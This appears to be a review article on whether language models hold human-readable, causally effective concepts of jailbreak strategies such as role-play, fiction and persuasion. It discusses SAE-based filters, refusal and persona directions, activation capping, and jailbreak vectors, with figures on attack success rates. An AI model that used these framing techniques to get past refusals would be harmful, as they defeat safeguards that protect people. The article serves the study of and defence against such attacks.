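# Human-readable concepts of jailbreak strategies in language models, and how to verify them causally

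## What a jailbreak strategy, a feature and a concept are

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the models they release to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks are written in ordinary prose that sets the request inside a story, gives the model a role to play, or argues that an answer is justified. Others encode the request or translate it into a less common language.

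Researchers have also begun to examine what happens inside models as they process such prompts. Some report features that respond to jailbreaks and match themes a person can name, such as role-play or fiction. If a model relied on these themes, a developer could watch for or weaken them. But a feature can respond to fiction without affecting whether the model refuses, and papers often use the word "concept" whether or not the feature has that effect.

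### The topic of a request and its disguise

A jailbreak strategy is the way an attacker disguises or frames a request to try to get an answer the model would refuse to give if asked plainly. Examples include role-play, fiction, persuasion and encoding. The strategy is separate from the harm topic, which is what the request is about, such as fraud or violence. As a harmless example of fictional framing, someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg could ask for a scene in which a ship's cook explains it to a new hand. The topic is the same as if they had asked directly, but the framing is different.

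Red teamers, who attack models to find their weak points, often arrange their test prompts on a grid of risks and attack styles. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes an archive with 10 risks on one axis and 12 attack styles on the other, which gives 120 prompts per run. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) crosses risk categories with six ways of asking, including plain questions, role play, false premises and moral dilemmas. People wrote the second paper's instructions for each way of asking separately for each broad risk category, so role play about fraud and role play about violence may differ in more than their topic.

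Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, put the split into a formula. They treat a prompt X as the product of a goal G and a framing F, written X = S(G, F). The goal is the particular request (the harm topic is the category it falls under), and the framing is the manner of presentation. The idea comes from framing theory in psychology, where the same medical odds can draw different reactions as "90% survival" or "10% mortality". In their account the model complies when

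ω(F)ᵀ(r − b) > U

where r lists the rewards of doing the task, b the penalties, U is a threshold, and ω(F) is a set of weights that the framing supplies. Take two considerations, usefulness and risk, with net payoffs of 2 and −3, and a threshold of 0. A plain framing that weights both at 1 gives −1, and the model refuses. A story that halves the weight on risk gives 0.5, and the model complies, though the request has not changed. Farzam and colleagues posit this rule; they did not find these weights inside a network. It does state precisely what it would mean for a strategy to work while the topic stays fixed.

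They also built a set of 6,269 prompts on the same plan. A language model rewrote existing prompts, first changing the goal while keeping the framing, then changing the framing while keeping the goal. The set also includes each goal with no framing. They point out that, even so, not every goal fits every framing in fluent text. Some mixing of topic and strategy is therefore inherent in the language, and it will complicate any attempt to find an internal signal for the strategy alone.

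### Wrapping a request and rewriting it

Attackers can disguise a request in two ways, which *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) calls wrapper attacks and re-writer attacks. A wrapper attack inserts the original request, word for word, into a ready-made template. A re-writer attack paraphrases the request or replaces it with new text, often using another language model. An earlier survey, *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (2024), makes much the same distinction between template-based and neural prompt-to-prompt attacks.

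The same strategy can fall on both sides of this division. A fictional frame can be a template with a blank for the request, or a scene that a model writes around one particular request. Assogba and colleagues test persuasion mostly through rewriting attacks, which include appeals to evidence, authority and logic.

After a wrapper attack, the original words are still in the prompt, so a researcher can compare the model's internal state on the same words with and without the template. Assogba and colleagues use this comparison, so they could select features only from wrapper attacks. After a rewrite, there may be no shared words to compare. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, repeat or skip tokens of the plain request to match the jailbreak's length, then pair the two position by position. They concede that this pairing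 is arbitrary, but report that other pairings gave similar results.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector **h** of d numbers for each token, called an activation. Most models keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Researchers can record the residual stream or the separate outputs of the two parts of a layer: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, which processes each token separately. A token's activation also depends on the tokens before it, so the word "egg" has different activations in the plain question and the ship's-cook scene.

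A direction is a fixed vector **v** in the same space, along which some property is thought to vary. The dot product **h** · **v**, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, measures how strongly an activation **h** points that way. Much interpretability work starts from the hypothesis that meaningful properties correspond to single directions, which may be too simple. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note that a concept may need several dimensions, in which case different datasets can lead researchers to different directions, each capturing only part of the concept.

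The usual way to find a direction for a known property is to train a probe. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes probes as typically linear classifiers or shallow neural networks that learn to predict a property from activations. To make one for fiction, a researcher collects prompts with and without a story, records the activation at one layer for each, and fits weights **w** and an offset b so that

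p = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + b))

comes out near 1 for stories and near 0 for the rest. The weights **w** are themselves a direction. The researcher has to know beforehand what to look for, though, and has to supply the labelled examples.

### Sparse autoencoders

Reading the d numbers of an activation one at a time does not help much, because a single number usually takes part in many unrelated properties. On a common hypothesis, called superposition, models represent more properties than they have dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap without being told which properties to find. It takes an activation **h** and computes

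**z** = σ(W_enc **h** + b_enc)

**ĥ** = W_dec **z** + b_dec

The encoder (first line) turns the d numbers of **h** into F numbers, with F much larger than d. The function σ sets most of them to zero; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder (second line) uses the remaining nonzero numbers to rebuild the activation as **ĥ**. Each entry of **z** is a feature. Its value is the feature's strength on that token, and the matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction in activation space. A feature "fires" when its strength is above zero.

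Training adjusts the matrices to minimise a sum of two terms. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the features, with λ setting the balance. For the smallest model in their study, they trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features and aimed for 80 or 160 active features per token. With 16,000 features and a target of 80, about one feature in 200 is active on a given token.

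A toy version has two dimensions and three features. The encoder's rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5), with offsets −0.5, 0 and 0. The decoder's columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), with no offset, and σ is ReLU. Suppose the first feature corresponds to stories, the second to cooking and the third to computer code.

| Where the token comes from | **h** | **z** | **ĥ** |
|---|---|---|---|
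| The plain egg question | (0.2, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| The ship's-cook scene | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2, 0) | (2.5, 2) |
| A line of computer code | (−2, −2) | (0, 0, 2) | (−2, −2) |

For the ship's-cook scene, the story feature comes to 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the cooking feature to 2. The code feature comes to −1.5 − 1 = −2.5, which ReLU sets to zero. The decoder then adds 2.5 × (1, 0) and 2 × (0, 1) to get (2.5, 2), whose first entry is 0.5 lower than the original's. Real SAEs also leave some error. The cooking feature is equally strong in the plain question and in the scene, while the story feature appears only in the scene. Someone searching for a strategy looks for this pattern. Three features fit into two dimensions because they are not all active at once.

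Joshi and colleagues point out that several different sparse decompositions can reach similar scores on the same activations. Features with low error are therefore not necessarily the only correct ones, and another training run may divide stories and cooking differently.

### How a feature gets its label

The SAE's arithmetic produces tens of thousands of features without names, so someone has to attach a word like "story" to the first feature afterwards. The common procedure is to run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, record each feature's strength on every token, and collect the passages where a given feature fires most strongly. A person or another language model then reads those passages and writes a short description of what they share, called the label. Researchers can check the label by using it to predict whether the feature will fire on passages that weren't used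 to write it.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, where a concept is something people can describe in ordinary language. Many features don't meet this definition. *ConceptGuard* (2025), which looks for jailbreak features in the first block of a model, found that most features hardly fired at all. It ranked the active ones from "junk" to "rich" based on each feature's top 100 tokens. Of the 134 rich features, 131 fired strongly on prompts from the same category, illegal and dangerous activities, so knowing that a feature fires on jailbreaks in that category does little to distinguish one strategy from another. Many of the features were also polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things.

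A label describes the text that activates a feature, which may not match the feature's effect on the answer. For example, when Kumar and Ahuja used labelled features to explain one successful jailbreak, the last change that restored the refusal was an increase in a feature that activates most strongly on harmless questions. They suspect they had misread that feature.

### Three things "the model has a concept of this strategy" can mean

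Researchers learn what a feature or direction does by changing it while the model runs. Ablation removes a feature or direction from the activations to show what the model writes without it. Steering adds a scaled direction to the activations. Activation patching replaces an activation, or its part along one direction, with the value from another prompt.

Such experiments take more work than reading activations, and papers often word their claims more strongly than their experiments justify. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and compared what each claim asserted with what the method behind it could establish. Roughly half of the claims could be taken to mean more than the evidence supported. They acknowledge that the count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it is a better measure of loose wording than of false findings. For jailbreak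 strategies, it helps to separate three claims.

The weakest claim is that a researcher can read the strategy from the model's activations. A probe is evidence for this if it also works on topics and wordings absent from its training data. Without that check, a probe for fiction might only be detecting length, because prompts that contain a story are longer. Farzam and colleagues offer evidence for this claim by training a small network to split a model's activation into a goal vector and a framing vector. In one Llama model, differences in framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing vector and differences in goal for 18%; in a Qwen model, the figures were 29% and 20%. The framing can therefore be read from this vector, but the vector also contains a good deal of information about the goal. The researchers also found the two signals strongest at different layers. They take this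 to suggest that models process goal and framing through distinct pathways, but a correlation is not enough to establish that.

A stronger claim is that a single feature matches the strategy in a way people can name. To support this claim, the feature's label should correctly predict both when the feature fires and when it doesn't. A feature for fiction as a disguise should fire on story jailbreaks about fraud, violence and other topics, but not on the same requests made plainly. If it fires just as strongly on harmless stories, it should be labelled "fiction", because "fiction as a disguise" would claim too much. There may be no single matching feature even when a probe can detect the strategy, since the strategy may be spread over many features. All of this evidence is correlational, however carefully one collects it.

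The strongest claim is that the model uses the feature to determine whether it refuses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the difference between carrying information and being used with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A walker relies only on the information about the streets, so on Yetman's account the map represents the streets and not the ink. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, likewise requires that the rest of the model use the information, and also that it be possible for the model to get the property wrong. A feature for fiction could be present whenever there is a story and still have no effect on whether the model refuses.

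Only an intervention can rule that out. In the notation of Joshi and colleagues, a probe shows that p(y | **h**), the chance of refusal given the activation, differs from the overall rate p(y). An intervention compares p(y | do(**h** := **h̃**)), the rate after the experimenter sets the activation to a new value, with the rate without intervention. The work on refusal by He and colleagues includes both kinds of evidence. They first selected features that fired often and strongly while a model was writing a refusal, which is correlational evidence. They then found that steering with these features moved the model toward refusing. This supports a causal claim about refusal, but it doesn't show whether any feature for a jailbreak strategy has such an effect.

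In the corresponding experiment for a strategy, the researcher starts with a jailbreak that works, weakens the strategy's feature without changing the request or its topic, and records whether the model now refuses. If weakening the feature increases refusals on average over many prompts, the feature matters under the conditions tested. Explaining why a particular jailbreak succeeded is harder, because it requires knowing what the model would have done on that same prompt if only the feature had been different. A feature that passes the test only on requests about fraud would not yet be a strategy concept, because that term implies the same effect across topics and wordings.

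## The view that models hold readable concepts of jailbreak strategies

One account of how jailbreaks work is that language models hold concepts of jailbreak strategies that people can read. Models learn from a lot of fiction, drama and argument, so they probably represent whether a passage is a story or whether someone is playing a part. If people can also read these representations, they could see why a filter built from named features blocked a prompt, which would make the filter's mistakes easier to correct.

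### A safety filter built from labelled features

Aswal and Hudelot (2025) state a strong form of the view in *LLMSymGuard*, concluding that language models learn "human-interpretable concepts from jailbreaks". They build a filter out of those concepts. They later retitled the paper *ConceptGuard*, and the earlier discussion of its junk and rich features uses that title. The figures here come from the original version.

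Aswal and Hudelot started with 1,500 harmful prompts, 500 from each of three public collections, on subjects from hate speech to credit card fraud. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 rewrote the direct questions as indirect, disguised ones. They tested the prompts on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta. Because they wanted to study only jailbreaks that work, they kept only the prompts that drew a harmful answer from Llama, as judged by GPT-4.1.

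They then trained an SAE on the attention part of the model's first layer. The SAE has 8,192 features, four times the 2,048 dimensions of the activations there. It was trained on about 1.2 million tokens, or about 150 per feature, all from the harmful prompts. An SAE trained this way is unlikely to learn features specific to ordinary conversation. The passages where a feature fires most strongly must also come from harmful prompts, because the training data contained nothing else.

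Aswal and Hudelot called a feature dead if its average strength over all tokens was 0.005 or less, which removed 7,719 features and left 473. For each remaining feature, they collected the 100 tokens on which it was strongest and measured how varied and how long those tokens were, and how many were function words such as "the". The features fell into two clusters on these measures. GPT-4.1 read the token lists and labelled 339 features "junk", because they fired mainly on function words, punctuation or stock phrases. It labelled the other 134 "rich", because they fired on words with a recognisable subject. One rich feature responds to text about crime, law enforcement and ways to evade it.

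The researchers identified what each rich feature was about by tracing its ten strongest tokens back to their prompts and looking up the kind of harm those prompts concerned. Two of the three prompt collections came with harm labels, and GPT-4.1 labelled the third. GPT-4.1 then grouped all the labels into broad categories such as hate speech, privacy and illegal activities.

The filter applies a rule to the 134 rich features. In nearly all the best-performing versions, a feature counts as active on a token when its strength exceeds

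τ = μ + γσ

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation on the training prompts, and γ sets how unusual the strength has to be. The rules differ in how much activity it takes to block a prompt. Two of them count activity over the whole prompt, and as printed their formulas are the same apart from the threshold. Aswal and Hudelot tried all the rules on 250 harmful prompts from a fourth collection and 250 general-purpose questions that GPT-4.1 wrote.

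| What blocks the prompt | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard, a classifier Meta trained to flag unsafe text | 39.2% | 0% |
| All 134 rich features active somewhere in the prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Any one rich feature active | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 activations in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 10 activations in the prompt | 70.0% | 23.6% |
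| At least 8 rich features active on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |

The last rule is the best by Aswal and Hudelot's measure, which is the share of harmful prompts blocked minus the share of safe questions blocked. It caught 197 of the 250 harmful prompts, about twice as many as Llama Guard, but it also blocked 54 of the 250 safe questions, while Llama Guard blocked none. Giving the two rates equal weight suits a test set that is half harmful. If 10 prompts in 1,000 were harmful, the same rates would mean blocking about 8 harmful prompts and 214 harmless ones. Aswal and Hudelot chose each rule's settings by searching over many combinations. They don't describe a separate set of prompts for that search, so the best results are probably somewhat better than the rules would achieve on new prompts.

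The rule that needs only one active feature flagged 91.2% of the safe questions, because in each of them at least one of the 134 rich features exceeded its mean by more than 3.5 standard deviations. A strong response from a single feature therefore hardly separates harmful text from harmless text. Most of the filter's information comes from how many features respond together.

### Harm topics in place of strategies

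A filter like this only needs the features to carry information about which prompts are harmful, which they do to some degree. The claim that the model holds concepts of jailbreaks also requires evidence that the model uses the features, which the study doesn't provide for jailbreak strategies.

Its categories are harm topics, such as "hate speech" and "privacy", and don't include strategies such as role-play or persuasion. Every prompt in the dataset also begins with the same phrase, which announces a hypothetical scenario, so comparisons within the data can't show which features depend on that framing and which would have fired without it.

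One feature did respond to the opening. In each of its strongest passages, it activated most strongly on the word "here" from that fixed phrase. Aswal and Hudelot classed the feature as junk, which is sensible for a feature that fires on boilerplate. But this boilerplate is the closest thing to a strategy in the dataset, and their procedure discards features that respond to it.

The rich features don't even correspond cleanly to topics. Each one fires strongly on prompts from several categories, with an average of just over three based on the reported totals. One example from the appendix has "vulnerabilities", "market", "cleaner", "animals", "screenplay" and "storyline" among its strongest tokens. Depending on what they were looking for, a reader could connect this feature to fiction because of the last two words or to computer crime because of the first.

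The choice of layer adds to the difficulty. In the first layer, attention has combined information across tokens only once, and that information is little more than the identities of single words. A feature there can detect that "screenplay" occurs nearby. Distinguishing a real request for a screenplay from a cover for something else requires relating the parts of the whole prompt, which a model is more likely to do in later layers. Aswal and Hudelot chose an early layer because previous research associates it with simple features, and they present the study as a proof of concept.

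Aswal and Hudelot also didn't ablate or steer any of the features. When a prompt meets their filter's rule, a developer can change the output by forcing a fixed refusal or making refusing words more likely. This doesn't show what the model would have done if the features themselves had been weaker. It is also unclear where the features come from. Aswal and Hudelot suspect that a model needs safety training before an SAE can find them, but they left the comparison with a model that lacks such training for later work.

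### What chance alone would give

Of the 134 rich features, 131 fall in the category of illegal and dangerous activities. If one of a feature's ten strongest prompts is enough to put it in a category, a large category will include most features by chance, so the count would not show that nearly every rich feature concerns crime.

Suppose that a fraction s of all prompts belongs to the category, and that a feature's ten prompts are independent random draws from the dataset. The chance that none of the ten belongs to the category is (1 − s)^10, so the chance that at least one does is

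P = 1 − (1 − s)^10

Aswal and Hudelot don't give s. If s were 30%, for example, P would be 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, and about 130 of the 134 features would fall in the category even if they fired on prompts at random.

| Assumed share of prompts in the category | Chance for one feature | Expected number out of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 120 |
| 30% | 97% | 130 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 134 |

If the category's share were 20%, the reported 131 would be more than chance usually produces. But the share could plausibly be higher, because the category includes dozens of labels, from theft and fraud to drug crimes and violence. Aswal and Hudelot attribute the count to this large number of labels and call their training data biased.

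The assumption of ten independent draws is too simple, because the procedure selects tokens, and several of a feature's strongest tokens can come from the same prompt or from similar ones. The counts for the other categories suggest that such overlap occurred: 87 features for hate speech, 74 for privacy, 70 for misinformation, 34 for mental health and 27 for prompts without a category. With ten draws, the formula implies that these five categories and illegal activities together make up only a little over 60% of the prompts. The shares should add up to 100% if each prompt has one category and the six categories cover them all. With six draws instead of ten, they add up to about 96%, and illegal activities would make up 47%.

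So either a feature's ten prompts overlap a good deal, or the features are more selective by topic than random ones would be. The published counts aren't enough to determine which. Shuffling the category labels among the prompts many times and recounting would give a fairer baseline, because it would leave the repeated prompts in place. The lists of strongest tokens are still some evidence that certain features respond to a particular subject, but the count of 131 adds very little to that evidence.

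### Directions for fiction and role-play

Better support for the view comes from later layers and from data with more than one kind of disguise. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined what a model learns from training to refuse jailbreaks. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmful requests disguised by several kinds of attack, balanced with harmless prompts. A standard harmfulness score for its answers to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

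They then compared the model's activations before and after this training. They fitted a matrix W and offset **b** to make W**x** + **b** as close as possible to T(**x**) on average, where **x** is an activation before training and T(**x**) is the corresponding one afterwards. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is. The difference W − I therefore describes how the change depends on the original activation. Singular value decomposition splits W − I into perpendicular directions and ranks them by the size of the change along each.

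Suppose activations have two dimensions, and training multiplies the first number of every activation by 1.8 and the second by 1.1. Then W − I has 0.8 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The top direction is (1, 0), with strength 0.8, and the next is (0, 1), with strength 0.1. The squared strengths are 0.64 and 0.01, so the top direction accounts for about 98% of the change. Similarly, one direction is enough in the first ten layers of the version of Llama that Pan and colleagues trained on example refusals. The number of directions needed peaks around the twentieth layer.

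In later layers, the top direction, which Pan and colleagues call the dominant direction, predicts whether the model refuses. The smaller directions are more interesting for strategy concepts because some of them seem to track how a request is disguised. To label a direction, the team measured how strongly an activation points along it, then traced that amount back through the layers to the words of the prompt, dividing it at each step among the parts that contributed. They illustrated the results with one prompt of their own, which combines an unrestricted persona, an imagined study, a divisive subject and a demand for a cheerful opening line.

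| Direction at layer 14 | Among its most relevant words | How Pan and colleagues read it | Contribution to the dominant direction at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "divisive", "ideologies" | Harmful subject | 0.517 |
| 2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | Hypothetical narrative | −0.108 |
| 5 | Pieces of the name ChatGPT | Role-play | 0.094 |
| 6 | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | An imagined scene with a demand for an agreeable answer | 0.086 |

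By these estimates, hypothetical wording makes refusal less likely, as one would expect if fiction helps a jailbreak. The name ChatGPT makes refusal slightly more likely.

There is little evidence for the labels, because all the ingredients occur together in one prompt. Many other prompts would be needed to show that direction 2 responds to fiction in general, even without the three words in the table. The role-play label involves a further guess. Direction 5 responds to the name ChatGPT, and Pan and colleagues suppose this is because role-play jailbreaks mention it often.

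They also labelled directions with the logit lens, which matches a direction to the vocabulary words it most resembles. For the hypothetical direction, it produced "safety", "help" and "happy", but none of the words about fiction. They argue that the logit lens doesn't suit directions of this kind. They may be right, but the label then depends on which method one trusts.

The interventions are more convincing. Removing direction 6 eliminated the trained model's ability to refuse one family of attacks, but it still refused the others. Suppressing most of the smaller directions together lowered refusals more broadly. The first result is close to what a strategy concept should produce, since removing a jailbreak concept common to all attacks would have affected the other families too. Attacks in the affected family rewrite requests as imagined scenes and typically ask for an agreeable opening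 line, the same combination that activates direction 6. The direction may therefore be responding to the opening line rather than the strategy. For the directions labelled fiction and role-play, the evidence consists of the estimates in the table and the joint suppression, which can't show what either direction does by itself.

Direction 6 also has the opposite effect from what the simplest form of the view predicts, since weakening it removes refusals instead of restoring them. A strategy concept could help the attacker by leading the model to treat a request as fiction, give less weight to the risk and comply. Weakening that concept would restore refusals. A concept could also help the defender, if the model has learned that a certain framing usually comes with a harmful request and refuses more readily when it appears. Weakening this kind of concept would remove refusals. Direction 2 looks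 like the first kind and direction 6 like the second. An experimenter who expected only restored refusals would count direction 6 as a failure, although the model clearly uses it.

The way Pan and colleagues found their directions explains part of this. The directions come from W − I, which contains only what changed during training on these attacks. Pan and colleagues point out that a feature the model already had, such as one for toxic content, may be missing because it didn't have to change during training. The method therefore can't show whether the original model, which the jailbreaks worked on, had a concept of fiction.

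The trained model may also have learned something shallow. Pan and colleagues varied how many examples of each attack the training data contained. With ten examples, the success rate of an attack that nests the request inside another text fell from 61% to zero. For the rewriting attack that direction 6 concerns, ten examples lowered the rate only from 82% to 75%, and it took 160 to reach 5%. Attacks with a recognisable form may be easier to learn than attacks that find new wording each time. Pan and colleagues suspect that safety training picks up spurious correlations, meaning surface patterns that happen to accompany known attacks.

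### Role-play and the default persona

The best causal evidence for any one strategy concerns role-play. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied how models represent the characters they can play, and where the usual helpful assistant sits among them. The study used three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They listed 275 roles, including an editor, a jester, an oracle and a hive. For each role, the model gave 1,200 answers by responding to 240 questions under each of five instructions. Another language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the team averaged the activations over the in-character answers. This produced one vector for each role, or two if the model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes kept describing itself as an AI.

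They then looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most. At one end were fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts, and at the other were evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles lined up in much the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between any two. When the team added the model's ordinary answers, these fell almost at the consultants' end, only 3% of the full range away from the extreme. For their experiments they defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as

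**v** = (mean activation of ordinary answers) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

An activation's projection onto **v** is high when the model answers in its usual persona and low when it adopts another.

The team tested this reading by steering the models in 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. The models normally played these roles while still describing themselves as AI systems. When the team steered them away from the assistant end of the axis, they took on the roles more completely. Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. The label therefore predicted behaviour that the team hadn't used to construct the axis.

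The jailbreak tests used 1,100 pairs of an instruction to adopt a persona and a harmful question, covering 44 kinds of harm. When asked only the questions, the models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Adding the personas raised the rate to between 65.3% and 88.5%, depending on the model. A language model scored the answers, and its scores matched a human's on 91.6% of 200 samples.

Steering away from the assistant end increased harmful answers slightly, while steering towards it reduced them considerably. Refusals hardly rose with steering towards the assistant end, so counting only refusals would have missed most of the effect. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when a prompt had the model play an environmental extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, the steered model suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

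Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation, even when the model is already in its usual range. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues devised activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls too low on the axis:

**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

Here τ is the lowest value allowed along the axis. For example, if **v** has length 1 and τ = 2, an activation that measures 0.5 along the axis gives a minimum of −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5 times **v** and raises the value to 2. If the activation measures 3, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

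Lu and colleagues set τ near the average value for ordinary assistant answers and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks' original success rates were between 65.3% and 88.5%, and a 60% cut would leave them between 26% and 35%, so much of what makes these jailbreaks work lies outside the range that capping controls. A new set of jailbreaks might show a smaller reduction, because they chose the layers and the cap based on results on these same measures.

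The axis meets more of the conditions for a strategy concept than anything in the other two studies. Researchers can read it from the activations, its name predicts behaviour, and changing it changes how the model answers harmful questions. Still, it is much broader than role-play as a disguise, and "distance from the usual character" describes it better than "role-play jailbreak". Models also move along the axis without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations, all three models drifted away from the assistant end when users talked through emotional troubles or pressed them on whether an AI can be self-aware. Requests to write in a particular author's voice had a similar effect.

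The persona prompts also tie the strategy to the topic, because each persona suits its question, as the extremist does, and so brings in a harmful theme along with a character. In another experiment, the team separated the two by starting conversations with all 275 roles and unrelated questions, 2,750 openings in total, and following every opening with the same 440 harmful questions. The further a role had moved the model from the assistant end in the first turn, the more harmful answers the model tended to give in the second. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, which corresponds to roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.

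Harmfulness also depends partly on which character the model is playing. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, yet the model gives more harmful answers as the demon. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the usual character makes harmful traits possible but doesn't guarantee them. In this experiment, they measured the model's position along the axis but did not change it. Their causal evidence comes from prompts that mix strategy and topic, while their evidence from prompts that separate the two is correlational.

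Much of the axis seems to predate safety training. For Gemma, Lu and colleagues ran the same role-play answers through the base model, the version before any training as an assistant, and found nearly identical main directions among roles. Steering base models along the axis also made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants. This fits the intuition that models learn about characters from ordinary writing and that role-play jailbreaks exploit that knowledge. It also weakens Aswal and Hudelot's suspicion that safety training has to come first, at least for role-play jailbreaks, though the two studies looked for different things.

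Lu and colleagues measured the axis on the model's answers, so it shows which character the model is already writing as, but not whether anything inside the model marks the prompt as an attempted jailbreak. A model could write as a villain without representing that someone is using the villain as a cover. Pan and colleagues' Direction 6 is closer to such recognition, because it raises refusals for one kind of attack and they read it at the first token of the answer, but they had trained the model on that attack. All three studies used open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the larger commercial systems internally recognise a jailbreak attempt.

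## The view that jailbreaks share one mechanism

Some researchers think that jailbreaks as different as fiction, poems, personas and strings of nonsense characters all succeed by changing the same few quantities inside the model. In their view, these include how strongly the model represents the request as harmful and how strongly it tends to refuse. If they are right, a jailbreak can succeed even if the model has no concept of fiction or persuasion. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) write in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism". He, Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim in *JailbreakScope*, describing the mechanisms they found as independent of both the model and the attack.

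The idea grew out of work by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on a single direction in its activations, called the refusal direction. Later work has qualified this finding. Ball and colleagues point to Marshall and colleagues (2024), who distorted harmless answers less by accounting for a constant offset and for how much of the refusal signal was already present. Pan and colleagues also found a dominant direction that predicts refusal, along with smaller directions that affect refusal for particular attacks. It is unclear what the refusal direction represents, because models usually refuse the same requests that they register as harmful.

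Most of these studies build directions the way Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis, as a difference between two averages. They compare directions by cosine similarity,

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### Using one attack's vector against another

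Ball and colleagues collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. The types include unrestricted personas, poems, encyclopedia articles, odd style rules, and nonsense suffixes found by automated search. They left out standard text encodings such as Base64, so their results provide little evidence about encoding as a strategy.

For each jailbreak type that worked often enough, they ran 282 requests through the model with and without the jailbreak and recorded the residual stream in a middle layer at the end of the instruction. The average difference between the two sets of recordings is that type's jailbreak vector. The four models that were easiest to jailbreak each had 12 to 14 vectors. All the vectors within a model pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66.

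Vectors from one model might resemble each other for reasons unrelated to jailbreaking, so the team built two more for comparison. One came from translating the requests into Italian, which seldom got the model to answer, and the other from happy and sad statements. Both were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors were to each other. However, a jailbreak usually adds text and instructions to the plain request, and a translation doesn't, so the added material could still explain some of the similarity among jailbreak vectors.

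The more important test was whether subtracting one type's vector also weakens jailbreaks of other types. Ball and colleagues took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type, so the success rate without steering was 100%. They had not used any of these jailbreaks to build the vectors. They scaled all the vectors to the same length, then subtracted one at a time from the activations while the model ran. They also ran a smaller version of the test on three Llama models that resist most jailbreaks.

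| Model | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vectors subtracted | Same vectors with harmfulness taken out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.3% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.2% | 14.1% | 35.4% |

The figures are the share of jailbreaks that still worked, averaged over vectors and attack types. In the first four models, more than 90% of the pairings behind each average combine a vector with an attack type other than the one it came from. The vector from the nonsense suffixes reduced the success rate of every other type to zero in both Vicuna models and in Qwen, although these suffixes have no theme a person could name.

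Some pairings worked much less well. In MPT, subtracting the vector from one encyclopedia framing left 55% of the jailbreaks based on style rules effective. The Llama results come from only 37 to 50 jailbreaks of two or three types. Random vectors alone stopped between 15% and 43% of the jailbreaks, sometimes because the model no longer addressed the question. Subtracting jailbreak vectors also lowered Qwen's score on a test of general knowledge by up to 16 percentage points, compared with at most 5 for the other models.

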